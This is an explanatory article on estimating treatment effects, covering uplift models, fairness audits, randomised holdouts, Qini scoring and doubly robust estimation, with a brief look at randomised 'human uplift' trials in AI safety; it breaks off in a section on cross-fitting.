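# Measuring treatment effects when the counterfactual is never observed: uplift models, fairness audits and trials of AI safeguards

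## What a treatment effect is, and two meanings of "uplift"

A treatment effect is the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. A treatment can be anything that someone can give or withhold, such as a drug, a discount, a tutor or access to a chatbot. Software now often decides who gets a treatment, and auditors want to know whether the treatment helps and whether it serves some groups worse than others. AI safety researchers similarly want to know how access to a model, or a filter on it, changes the amount of harm people do. None of them can directly observe the effect on any one person, because nobody can both receive an intervention and go without it.

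In India, for example, the non-profit ARMMAN sends short automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and roughly 22% of them drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but there are far more mothers than health workers can call. From April 2022 an AI system named SAHELI helped choose whom to call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 350,000 mothers benefited. The underlying model uses the details a mother gives at registration, including her age, education and income, to predict how likely she is to listen next week with and without a live call. It makes both predictions for the case where she has been listening and for the case where she has not. The system turns the four probabilities into a priority score, and health workers call the mothers at the top of the list.

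Suppose a health worker calls a mother on Monday, and the mother listens to a message on Thursday. The call may have persuaded her, or she might have listened anyway. ARMMAN has a record of the week in which she got the call, but no one can observe what she would have done that week without it.

Trying both options in turn does not solve this. Suppose nobody called her last week and she did not listen, then this week she got a call and listened. Ding (2023), in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference*, works through the same mistake with a headache and an aspirin. One person at two times counts as two units, with four possible outcomes between them, and the records show only two of the four. The before-and-after comparison gives the right answer if, without a call, she would not have listened this week either. No data can confirm that, and mothers start and stop listening even when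 nobody calls them.

### Potential outcomes and averages

Statisticians write the two possibilities as potential outcomes. Let T = 1 if a person gets the treatment and T = 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome that the person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) the outcome without it. The outcome that anyone actually sees is

Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0),

so the treatment decides which of the two values shows up. The effect on person i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and one half of that subtraction is always absent. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the whole subject in these terms, as a missing-data problem.

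Averages are easier to get at. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes in a population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, an analyst can estimate E[Y(1)] from one set of people and E[Y(0)] from another, without needing both values for anyone. In one SAHELI trial, Verma and colleagues randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three groups of 3,000. One group got no live calls, while two versions of the model scheduled calls for the other two. The researchers counted a mother as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and they added up the falls in engagement from week to week. The group without calls lost 1,765 mother-weeks of engagement. The group under the better model lost 560 fewer, a reduction of 31%, or about one extra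 week of listening for every five mothers, though nobody can identify which mothers gained those weeks.

An average over everyone is of little use for deciding whom to call. For that an analyst needs the conditional effect, the average treatment effect among people who share given characteristics X:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The overall average effect is the average of the conditional effects, weighted by group size. Suppose a call raises the chance of listening by 20 percentage points among first-time mothers, who make up 40% of the population, and lowers it by 5 points among the rest. The average effect is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 points, which does not show that the call helps first-time mothers a lot and slightly harms the other 60%.

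### Four ways to respond

When the outcome is yes or no, Y(0) and Y(1) can combine in four ways, which gives four types of person. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) uses marketing's names for these types, applied to customers who may or may not buy a product. The last column of the table below applies the same types to a made-up population of twenty Greek gods and other mythical figures from the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), where the treatment is a heart transplant and the good outcome is survival.

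| Type | Without treatment | With treatment | Effect | Number among the twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would act anyway ("sure thing") | good | good | 0 | 4 |
| Would never act ("lost cause") | bad | bad | 0 | 4 |
| Acts only if treated ("persuadable") | bad | good | +1 | 6 |
| Put off by treatment ("do-not-disturb") | good | bad | −1 | 6 |

If all twenty patients received transplants, the four lost causes and the six whom the operation harms would die. If none did, the four lost causes and the six persuadables would die. Ten would die either way, so the average treatment effect is zero, although the operation decides whether twelve of the twenty live or die.

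A large, flawless trial in a population with these proportions would show 50% survival in both arms. So would a trial in a population of half sure things and half lost causes, where the transplant changes nobody's outcome. The result is therefore consistent with any share of persuadables from zero to one half. The general reason, given by Wang and colleagues, is that this share depends on how the two potential outcomes are related within the same person, which even a randomised experiment cannot reveal.

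A trial can pin down a difference:

τ(x) = (share of persuadables) − (share of people put off), among people with characteristics x.

A conditional effect of 10 points could come from a group with 10% persuadables and nobody put off, or from one with 30% persuadables and 20% put off. An uplift model finds kinds of people among whom persuadables outnumber those the treatment puts off, though descriptions of targeted campaigns often say it finds the persuadables. The two descriptions are equivalent only if the treatment puts nobody off, which may be safe to assume for a vaccination reminder but is less safe for a sales call.

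### Four assumptions

An analyst who wants to get from records to effects needs four assumptions.

The treatment has to be well defined, meaning that everyone who counts as treated got the same thing, or versions of it that work equally well. Lowering body mass index (BMI) is a standard example of a poorly defined treatment. People can do it through diet, exercise or surgery, and Ding points out that these can have quite different effects on lifespan, so "the effect of lowering BMI" has no single value. AI trials have the same problem when a developer updates the model during the trial, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discuss in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

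There must also be no interference, which means that one person's treatment doesn't change another person's outcome. Flu vaccination breaks this condition. If your friends get the vaccine, your own risk of flu falls whether or not you get it, so your outcome without the vaccine depends on whether they were vaccinated.

Next, there must be no unmeasured common causes, meaning that nothing outside the recorded characteristics X influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Ding shows why this matters with real data on kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery succeeded more often both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had used open surgery for 77% of the large stones but only 24% of the small ones, and large stones are harder to treat by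 either method. A hospital that had not recorded stone size would have wrongly concluded that the puncture worked better, and would have had no way to notice the error.

Skilful targeting can mislead in the same way. In a simulation of 500 patients, Ding sets the average effect of a treatment near −0.5, so it does harm on average, and has a "perfect doctor" treat only those who would benefit. The treated patients then score 2.17 points higher than the untreated. When the doctor flips a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. A model that chooses people well selects as that doctor does, but less perfectly, so a simple comparison of the people it chose with the people it passed over is distorted in the same way.

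The last assumption is overlap. The propensity e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment, and overlap requires

0 < e(x) < 1

for every kind of person. Suppose that a programme calls only mothers under 30. Its data then contain nothing about what a call does for older mothers, and any figure for them is extrapolation. A propensity just above zero is scarcely better, because a handful of treated people must stand in for many. For this reason the Oxford lecture notes *Causal assumptions* add a stricter version that keeps the propensity a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. A system that always takes the top of a ranked list violates overlap by design: people well below the cut-off have no chance of selection at all.

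Together the four assumptions allow the following steps:

E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] = E[Y | T = 1, X = x].

The first equality holds because treated and untreated people with the same x do not differ systematically (no unmeasured common causes). The second replaces a potential outcome with a recorded one, which requires a well-defined treatment and no interference. Overlap ensures that some people with characteristics x were treated, so there are outcomes to average. The same steps for the untreated give E[Y(0) | X = x], and subtracting this from E[Y(1) | X = x] gives the conditional effect. Statisticians then call the effect identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions would determine it exactly if the sample were unlimited.

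Outside an experiment, analysts have to take most of these assumptions on trust. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) lists the first three as untestable from observational data alone. Analysts can examine overlap, though this gets harder as the number of recorded characteristics grows. Random assignment rules out common causes and ensures overlap, since a coin flip doesn't depend on anything about the person and gives everyone a chance of either result. It doesn't stop friends from infecting each other or a developer from changing the product.

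### "Uplift" in marketing and in AI safety

In marketing and medicine, "uplift" usually means the conditional effect τ(x). An uplift model predicts this effect for each person, and an organisation uses the predictions to decide who receives the treatment. Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe a common method, which trains one model on people who got the treatment and another on people who did not, then applies both to a new person and subtracts the second prediction from the first.

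AI safety researchers also use "uplift" to mean how much more people can do with access to an AI system. The typical worry is that a chatbot might bring an untrained person closer to making a biological weapon than an internet search would. A human uplift study is a trial, usually randomised, that measures how this access changes what people can do, in dangerous fields or in ordinary ones such as programming and law.

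The confusion over "uplift" goes beyond these two meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a proposed standard published in May 2026, criticises scholars for using the word interchangeably with "treatment effect", "incremental impact", "performance evaluation" and "gain". It also finds that leading AI organisations contradict one another. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute associates uplift studies with bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the 2025 document cited gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and in a 2024 document applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human performance involved. These differences make it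 hard for policymakers to combine findings across studies.

The group's main objection is that the word "uplift" presupposes a positive effect, when a treatment effect can also be zero or negative. They would replace "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Paskov and colleagues keep the label because it is established in policy circles, but they call it a misnomer because some of these trials find no gain in performance, citing one by Becker and colleagues as an example.

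The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls the marketing sense "unrelated" to the safety sense. That fairly describes the two research communities, which rarely read each other's work, but the quantities are closely related. If T is access to an AI model and Y is success at a task, a human uplift study estimates an average treatment effect exactly as defined above. With enough participants, an analyst could also fit an uplift model to the results to estimate which kinds of user gain most. The two fields use the estimates differently. A marketer looks for people with a large effect in order to treat them, while a safety researcher who studies weapons hopes that the effect is zero.

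### Surrogates, and the rates in a fairness audit

"Surrogate" also has two meanings. A surrogate label is a prediction of whether a person should have been treated, which an auditor then uses as if it were the truth. Kadıoğlu and Michalský produce such labels by using a model to predict the potential outcome that was not observed. A surrogate outcome is an earlier or easier measurement used in place of the outcome of interest. In SAHELI, the surrogate outcome is listening to messages, and the real aim is healthier mothers and babies.

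With time and money, researchers can check a surrogate outcome directly by measuring the outcome it replaces. Verma and colleagues did some of this in a later trial, using a telephone survey about health behaviour after birth. Mothers who had received calls scored 0.306 on whether they were still taking calcium pills, against 0.244 for comparable mothers in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron tablets the scores were 0.283 and 0.234 (p = 0.098), a difference that misses the usual 0.05 threshold, although the researchers list it among their significant improvements. The survey moderately supports using listening as a stand-in for behaviour, which is itself a stand-in for health. A surrogate label cannot be checked this way, because the missing potential outcome never occurred and so cannot be measured.

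Fairness audits depend on such labels more than they may appear to. Three rates make up most of the common measures, and an auditor computes each one separately for every group:

- The selection rate is the share of a group whom the model selects for the intervention.
- The true positive rate is the share of those who should have been treated whom the model selected.
- The false positive rate is the share of those who should not have been treated whom the model selected anyway.

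Suppose that persuadables are the people who should be treated, and that there are 20 of them in group A and 40 in group B, with 100 people in each group. The model selects 30 people from each group, a selection rate of 30%. It selects 12 of the 20 persuadables in group A, a true positive rate of 60%, and 16 of the 40 in group B, a rate of 40%. The false positive rates are nearly equal, at 18 out of 80 (22.5%) in group A and 14 out of 60 (23.3%) in group B. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find no difference between the groups, even though a persuadable person is much less likely to be selected in group B than in group A.

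Calculating the selection rate requires only a list of whom the model chose. Without true labels, an auditor can compute only two of the six fairness measures that Kadıoğlu and Michalský compare, the two that use selection rates alone. The other four require the counts of persuadables (20 and 40), which even a perfect randomised trial does not determine.

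## Measuring an intervention with a randomised holdout

A randomised holdout is a group of people randomly chosen not to receive an intervention, so that a team can see what happens without it. Retailers use holdouts to find out whether a mailing increased sales. An AI developer could similarly withhold a safety filter from a random share of users, though at some risk to those users and to others. Because the groups are assigned at random, the holdout's average outcome estimates E[Y(0)] for everyone eligible, and the treated group's average estimates E[Y(1)].

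### Running the comparison

The team writes down who is eligible before assigning anyone, because later exclusions rarely affect both groups equally. If 300 letters are returned from wrong addresses, the team learns which treated people have moved house but not which held-out people have. Dropping those 300 people would leave the treated group with a smaller share of movers than the holdout.

A random number generator assigns each person either to the treated group, which is sent a letter, or to the holdout, which isn't. The analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, including treated people who never open the letter. People who open letters differ from people who don't, so comparing only the openers with the holdout would undo the randomisation. The trial therefore measures the effect of sending a letter, not of reading one.

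Next, before seeing any results, the team chooses the outcome and the time window. It must be able to measure the outcome in the same way in both groups. "Bought within six weeks" meets this requirement, but "used the coupon code" does not, because nobody in the holdout has a code, and treated customers who had already decided to buy will use one. Naming one main outcome also helps. If a treatment does nothing, a team that checks twenty independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, the sample size is generally based on a single primary outcome.

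When the window closes, the team compares the means. Suppose that 600 of 5,000 treated people respond and 500 of 5,000 held-out people do. The rates are 12% and 10%, so the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. Its standard error is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀] = √[(0.1056 + 0.09)/5,000] ≈ 0.0063,

where p₁ and p₀ are the two response rates and n₁ and n₀ the sizes of the groups. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.8 to 3.2 points. Treating 5,000 people therefore produced about 100 extra responses, and plausibly anything from 40 to 160. Treating the holdout as well would have produced about another 100, which is the price of the measurement.

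Companies often keep the holdout small so that fewer people go untreated. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, report that the holdout is commonly a tenth of the size of the treated group or smaller. If the team in the example had treated 9,000 of its 10,000 people, held out 1,000 and seen the same response rates, the interval would have run from just above 0 to 4 points. Most of that uncertainty would have come from the smaller holdout group.

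The last step is to fit an uplift model to the same records to estimate how the effect varies with people's characteristics. This requires randomising the treatment itself. The SAHELI trial randomised only which group each mother joined. Models still selected whom to call within their groups, so the records provide little evidence of how a call affects the mothers they didn't select. A team that already runs a model can collect this evidence by withholding the treatment from a random few of the people the model selects and giving it to a random few of the others.

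### How many people it takes

The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists, with a test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each arm is then about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 from zero, 80% of repeated trials will give a significant estimate. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula. For 90% power, the table in *Statistical primer* lists 1.28 in place of 0.84, which increases the required sample by about a third.

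| Rate without treatment | Rate with treatment | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 12 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 163,000 |

The first row is the planning calculation from *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment*, a study of older adults in Uganda. The last row uses rates that Radcliffe and Surry consider ordinary in marketing. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample size.

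Fitting an uplift model takes far more data than measuring the average effect. Suppose the team with 5,000 people per arm wants to know whether the effect differs between older and younger customers, who each make up half the sample. The standard error of the gap between the two effects is twice that of the overall effect, so the gap must reach about 2.5 points to be significant, while the average effect is only 2 points. Radcliffe and Surry offer two rules of thumb from experience. One is that the smaller arm should be at least ten times as large for modelling as for measuring the average. The other, for yes-or-no outcomes, is that the uplift multiplied by the size of each arm should be at least 500. Under these rules, a 2-point effect requires 38,000 and 25,000 people per arm respectively, so the example trial could measure its average effect but could not support much of an uplift model.

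### Why a response model picks the wrong people

Before uplift models, marketers used a "response model" to choose whom to contact. This model is trained only on treated people and predicts who will buy after a mailing. For example, a marketer might have two segments of 10,000 people each and enough money to contact only one segment.

| Segment | Response if treated | Response if untreated | Responses after contact | Responses caused by contact |
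|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 29% | 3,000 | 100 |
| B | 8% | 3% | 800 | 500 |

A response model ranks segment A first, and the campaign report will show 3,000 buyers, but 2,900 of them would have bought anyway. Each extra sale takes 100 contacts in segment A and only 20 in segment B. If the mailing contains a discount, contacting segment A can even lose money, because those 2,900 customers pay less for something they were going to buy.

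Radcliffe and Surry retell how US Bank ran into this problem with a mailing for an expensive product. Mailing every customer made a profit. Mailing only the top 30% from a response model brought in almost no extra sales, while mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, brought in 90% of the extra sales from mailing everyone. A mobile operator's campaign to keep customers had raised the share who left from 9% to 10%, but targeting only 30% of customers brought it below 8%. If both figures are right, the campaign must have cut departures by more than 3 percentage points in the chosen group and raised them by nearly 3 points or more among everyone else. Radcliffe and Surry both worked for companies that sold uplift modelling, so these results are probably better than typical.

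Radcliffe and Surry became interested in the problem around 1996, while consulting and building marketing software, and outlined a method in 1999 called "differential response modelling". Others independently developed similar ideas under the names "true lift", "net lift" and "incremental value modelling". The software company Quadstone kept the details of its algorithm a commercial secret for years, according to REF's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research. Radcliffe and Surry published their current version in 2011.

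### Three ways to build an uplift model

The two-model approach is the subtraction already described, with m₁ trained on treated people and m₀ on untreated people:

τ̂(x) = m₁(x) − m₀(x).

Separate models of the treated and control groups can be built with any prediction software, and if both were perfect, the difference between their predictions would be too. But each model is fitted to predict the outcome, not the difference. Radcliffe and Surry demonstrated the problem with 64,000 simulated records and two characteristics, x and y, each between 0 and 99. The outcome depended strongly on x, while the treatment effect depended only on y, rising from 3 to about 8. They fitted a decision tree to each group. Both trees split on x alone, so the difference between their predictions ignored y and captured only noise. A single tree built to find differences in uplift recovered the pattern.

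They designed that example to fail, and the wider evidence on the two-model approach is mixed. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, cite studies in which other methods often beat it, but it performed best in their illustration on 10,000 simulated customers. They had not tuned any of the models and did not intend the exercise to rank them.

The single-model approach trains one model f on everyone, with the treatment T as an extra input. To predict the effect for a new person, the analyst runs the model twice:

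τ̂(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0).

This uses all the data, but the model may give T little weight if T explains little of the outcome. A plain linear regression is worse because its single coefficient for T predicts the same effect for everyone. Victor Lo, who worked on direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, addressed this by adding terms that multiply T by each of the other characteristics.

The transformed-outcome approach replaces each person's outcome with a new number whose average is the treatment effect:

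Y* = Y × T/e(x) − Y × (1 − T)/(1 − e(x)),

where e(x) is the propensity, which a randomised trial fixes in advance. With a fair coin, e = ½, and Y* is 2Y for treated people and −2Y for untreated ones. In segment B above, the treated half would average 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 and the untreated half −2 × 0.03 = −0.06. The average of the two is 0.05, which is the 5-point effect. An analyst can therefore train any ordinary model to predict Y* from x, and its predictions are estimates of τ(x). The drawback is noise. Each person's Y* is 2, 0 or −2, and in segment B its standard deviation is about 0.47, more than nine times the effect.

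Analysts can also change the learning algorithm. Radcliffe and Surry's trees choose each split by the statistical significance of the difference in uplift between its two sides, which discourages the tree from splitting off small groups with extreme results. The X-learner, designed for small holdouts, uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes and then models the resulting differences. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* describes a large simulation study that favoured the X-learner whenever one group made up 85% or more of the sample, but warns that other simulations may lead to different recommendations.

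### Scoring a model when nobody's effect is visible

An analyst has to check an uplift model on groups because no individual's treatment effect is ever observed, whereas a bank can check a credit model by waiting to see who defaults. The test set is a random sample of trial participants from both arms whose data were not used in training. The analyst sorts these people by predicted uplift, divides the list into slices and compares the outcomes of treated and untreated people within each slice. The predictions use only characteristics recorded before treatment, so the treated and untreated people in a slice differ only by chance, apart from the treatment itself.

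In the following made-up test set, each slice holds 250 treated and 250 untreated people.

| Slice, by predicted uplift | Treated who respond | Untreated who respond | Measured effect | Running total of extra responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 45 (18%) | 20 (8%) | +10 points | 25 |
| Second quarter | 35 (14%) | 25 (10%) | +4 points | 35 |
| Third quarter | 25 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 0 | 35 |
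| Bottom quarter | 15 (6%) | 30 (12%) | −6 points | 20 |

The running total, plotted against the share of people treated, is the Qini curve. Its height after the first k people on the list is

g(k) = Y₁(k) − Y₀(k) × N₁(k)/N₀(k),

where Y₁ and Y₀ count the treated and untreated responders so far, and N₁ and N₀ count the treated and untreated people. The ratio corrects for groups of unequal size. Picking people at random would give a straight line from 0 to 20, passing through 5, 10 and 15, and the model's curve lies 20, 25 and 20 above it at those points. The Qini coefficient is the area between curve and line, here 0.25 × (20 + 25 + 20) = 16.25. A useless ranking scores about zero. The curve also has a practical reading: treating the top half gains 35 responses, while treating everyone gains only 20 because the bottom quarter loses 15.

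Some analysts instead plot an "uplift curve", which is the difference in response rates multiplied by the number of people so far. *We Have It Covered* (2025) notes that under random assignment the two curves are nearly proportional, so the choice between them matters little.

Kou (2026), in *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, applied these methods to a national programme in Singapore that gives home monitors to people with high blood pressure. After six months, 74.2% of participants had controlled blood pressure, against 69.0% of similar non-participants. Kou ranked patients in a test set by predicted uplift. The measured difference was 19 points in the top tenth (95% interval roughly 8 to 30), 12 points in the next 40% and near zero in the 40% after that. In the bottom tenth it was −7, with an interval that included zero. Five types of model had overlapping scores in cross-validation.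 A simple hand-made rule, based on the characteristics the models relied on most, beat four of the five on the test set, and all five among patients whose blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start.

However, Kou did not randomise patients but matched participants to non-participants on recorded characteristics, and patients who agree to monitor themselves at home may also be more careful about taking their pills. Ranking patients can then identify groups in which participants differ most from their matches, whether or not the programme caused the difference. Patients without a match also tended to have higher blood pressure and more recent diagnoses, much like the patients who seemed to benefit most, so there is least data on the kind of patient for whom the effect looks largest. As a next step, Kou suggests a doubly robust adjustment, which combines a model of the outcome with a model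 of who gets treated.

### What the scores cannot show

Even with perfect randomisation, these scores are noisy. In the made-up test set, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points for the top quarter and from about −2 to 10 for the second. Surry and Radcliffe, in *Quality measures for uplift models*, report many real campaigns in which no tenth of the ranking differed detectably from the overall average, so they had to use fifths or thirds instead. This happens because drawing a Qini curve requires estimating average effects, with the usual sample-size problems, as *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) observes. Analysts can report the uncertainty as confidence intervals, obtained by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) gives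 a proof that justifies these intervals for Qini and related scores.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may be poor or the treatment may work about equally well for everyone. In the second case, even a perfect model would score zero. *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination* (2026) examines how three scores used in medicine change with the distribution of treatment effects. There is also no usable maximum to compare a score with. The theoretical best curve puts every treated responder first and every untreated responder last, but Surry and Radcliffe point out that this may be impossible for any model, even with perfect information.

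A single number for the whole curve can also hide the fact that which model is better depends on how many customers are contacted. Radcliffe and Surry give an example in which one model yields 450 extra sales and another 380 when each is used to choose 20% of customers, but the first yields fewer than the second when more than 40% are chosen. If a sale is worth $150 and contacting each 1% of customers costs $1,000, the highest possible profit is $62,000 with the first model, from contacting 40% of customers, and $70,500 with the second, from contacting 60%.

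A model can also rank people well but estimate effects inaccurately. Researchers usually test accuracy on semi-simulated data, which pair real people's characteristics with invented outcomes so that the true effects are known. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) examines whether such benchmarks rank models in the same order as scores that an analyst can compute on real data. Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, found that this depends on the benchmark. Across 100 versions of a standard benchmark based on an infant health programme, models' Qini rankings had almost no correlation with their accuracy rankings (0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.16). Rankings by a version of the area under the uplift curve had a correlation of 0.56. On two other benchmarks, the correlations for Qini were 0.48 and 0.39. Li links the failure to the way Qini weights each point on the curve by the number of people treated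 up to that point, but could not find a property of the data that predicts when it will happen. All three benchmarks had continuous outcomes, such as spending. For yes-or-no outcomes, Li did not find that Qini diverged from the other ranking scores in this way.

A randomised test set does allow a direct comparison of accuracy between two models. Since Y* averages to the true effect among people with the same characteristics,

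E[(Y* − τ̂)²] = E[(Y* − τ)²] + E[(τ − τ̂)²].

The first term on the right is noise that is the same for every model, so the model with the lower score on the left is closer to the truth. Gutierrez and Gérardy derive a version of this result, and *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) likewise evaluates estimators by relative error. In segment B, a model that correctly predicts 0.05 scores 0.2175 and a model that predicts no effect scores 0.2200. The difference, 0.0025, is the second model's squared error. Neither score shows how far its model is from the truth, because the amount of noise in each score is unknown.

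Ranking scores also don't measure whether the level of the predictions is right. Adding 10 points to every prediction in the made-up test set would leave the Qini curve unchanged, but a team that treats everyone with a positive predicted effect might then treat the bottom quarter, where the treatment does harm. A model that predicts the average effect for everyone gets the level right on average but doesn't help the team choose between people.

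Li used data from a job-training experiment to test what happens when a model is chosen without checking the level of its predicted effects. The rule was to treat anyone whose predicted effect was at least zero. Choosing a model by its Qini score worked no better than choosing at random, and the resulting risk of a bad outcome was 14–15% higher than with a model chosen directly for low risk. Recalibrating the cut-off on held-out data removed 81% of that extra risk. The figures come from ten re-splits of a single sample, so their size is uncertain, but the problem follows logically from the fact that a Qini score depends on how a model ranks people, not on the level of its predictions. When Li instead fixed the number of people to treat, the extra risk disappeared. A programme like SAHELI, with more mothers than its health workers can call, therefore mainly needs a good ranking, whereas a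 clinic that can treat everyone also needs to know at what point in the ranking treatment stops helping.

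## Correcting for treatment that was not assigned at random

Most records of an intervention come from ordinary operation, where doctors, customers or algorithms decided who got it. As a result, treated and untreated people differ even before treatment. If the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, an analyst can correct for this by predicting the missing outcomes, or by giving extra weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. Kou proposes a doubly robust adjustment that combines the two methods.

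### Two ways to correct

Ding's kidney-stone figures can illustrate each correction. Suppose 500 patients have small stones and 500 have large ones, and surgeons use open surgery on 24% of the small stones and 77% of the large ones. The raw success rate is then 5 points lower for open surgery than for the puncture, only because surgeons use open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

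Outcome regression applies the two-model approach to a whole population and averages the predicted differences. Here the models are just the success rates for small and large stones, which are 93% and 73% with open surgery and 87% and 69% with the puncture. If all 1,000 patients had open surgery, the predicted success rate would be (93 + 73)/2 = 83%. If all had the puncture, it would be (87 + 69)/2 = 78%, so open surgery is now 5 points better.

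Inverse-propensity weighting weights each treated person by 1/e(x) and each untreated person by 1/(1 − e(x)), so patients who had the less common operation for their stone size count for more. The method does not require a model of the outcome.

| Stone and operation | Patients | Weight | Patients they stand for | Successes after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open surgery | 120 | 1/0.24 = 4.17 | 500 | 465 |
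| Large, open surgery | 385 | 1/0.77 = 1.30 | 500 | 365 |
| Small, puncture | 380 | 1/0.76 = 1.32 | 500 | 435 |
| Large, puncture | 115 | 1/0.23 = 4.35 | 500 | 345 |

The weighted success rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture, again a difference of 5 points. In symbols, the estimate is the average over all patients of

T × Y/e(X) − (1 − T) × Y/(1 − e(X)),

which is the transformed outcome Y* with an estimated propensity in place of a known one.

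The two methods agree exactly here because stone size has only two values, so the analyst can calculate every rate directly from the records. With dozens of characteristics, hardly any patients match on all of them, and the analyst has to estimate the rates with fitted models. Errors in the outcome models can then bias outcome regression, and errors in the propensity model can bias weighting.

### The doubly robust score

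The doubly robust score combines the two. For each person it is

φ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T × [Y − m₁(X)]/e(X) − (1 − T) × [Y − m₀(X)]/(1 − e(X)).

As before, X, T and Y are the person's recorded characteristics, treatment and outcome, m₁(X) and m₀(X) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and e(X) is the estimated propensity. The average of φ over everyone estimates the average treatment effect. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) cites Newey (1994) and Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) for the score.

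The first two terms are outcome regression. The other two measure the prediction errors on the recorded outcomes and weight them to represent everyone.

Suppose a coin flip decides who gets a letter, so e = ½. The true response rates are 15% with the letter and 10% without it, an effect of 5 points. The models correctly predict 15% with the letter but wrongly predict 2% without it, so outcome regression gives an effect of 13 points.

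| Percentage points | Treated half | Untreated half |
|---|---|---|
| Model difference, m₁ − m₀ | 13 | 13 |
| Average prediction error | 15 − 15 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Correction | 0/0.5 = 0 | −8/0.5 = −16 |
| Average score | 13 | −3 |

The overall average is (13 − 3)/2 = 5 points, which is correct. Neither column estimates an effect by itself, so the −3 does not mean that the letter would discourage the untreated half.

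To show why one correct model is enough, we write μ₁ and μ₀ for the true average outcomes with and without treatment among people with the same characteristics x.

Suppose first that the propensity is right. A share e of these people got the treatment, and their prediction errors average μ₁ − m₁, so the third term of the score averages e × (μ₁ − m₁)/e = μ₁ − m₁. Adding this to the first term, m₁, gives μ₁, however wrong m₁ was. The terms for untreated people give μ₀ in the same way, so the score averages μ₁ − μ₀, the true effect.

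Now suppose the outcome models are right but the propensity is wrong. The prediction errors average zero in both groups, and dividing them by the wrong propensity doesn't change that. That leaves m₁ − m₀, which equals μ₁ − μ₀.

There is no such guarantee if both models are wrong. If the analyst also believed that 80% of people had got the letter, the correction for the untreated half would be −8/0.2 = −40 points. The estimate would be (13 − 27)/2 = −7 points, further from the truth than outcome regression alone. Small errors in both models do little harm, however, because the error in the estimate depends on their product. If the analyst predicted 9% instead of 10% without the letter, and used a propensity of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 4.9 points. Simple weighting lacks this protection, and Ahrens and colleagues advise against using it with general machine-learning models.

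*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tests how well these methods estimate the average outcome under a rule that treats a top-ranked share of people. With the true propensities, weighting was off by more than 10% in 6% of the settings tested. With estimated propensities, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, while the typical error of the doubly robust estimate stayed near 4%. On one simulated dataset, a cruder outcome model raised the error of outcome regression from 3.6% to 9.9%, but raised the error of the doubly robust estimate only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Li generated the treatment assignments from a score that is hard to predict, so weighting would probably do better with simpler real-world assignments.

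### Cross-fitting

Flexible models can partly memorise their data. In the extreme case, m₁ and m₀ reproduce every recorded outcome exactly, so every prediction error is zero. The correction disappears, and the estimate is again just the difference between the models. Cross-fitting prevents this by scoring each person with models that were blind to that person's record:

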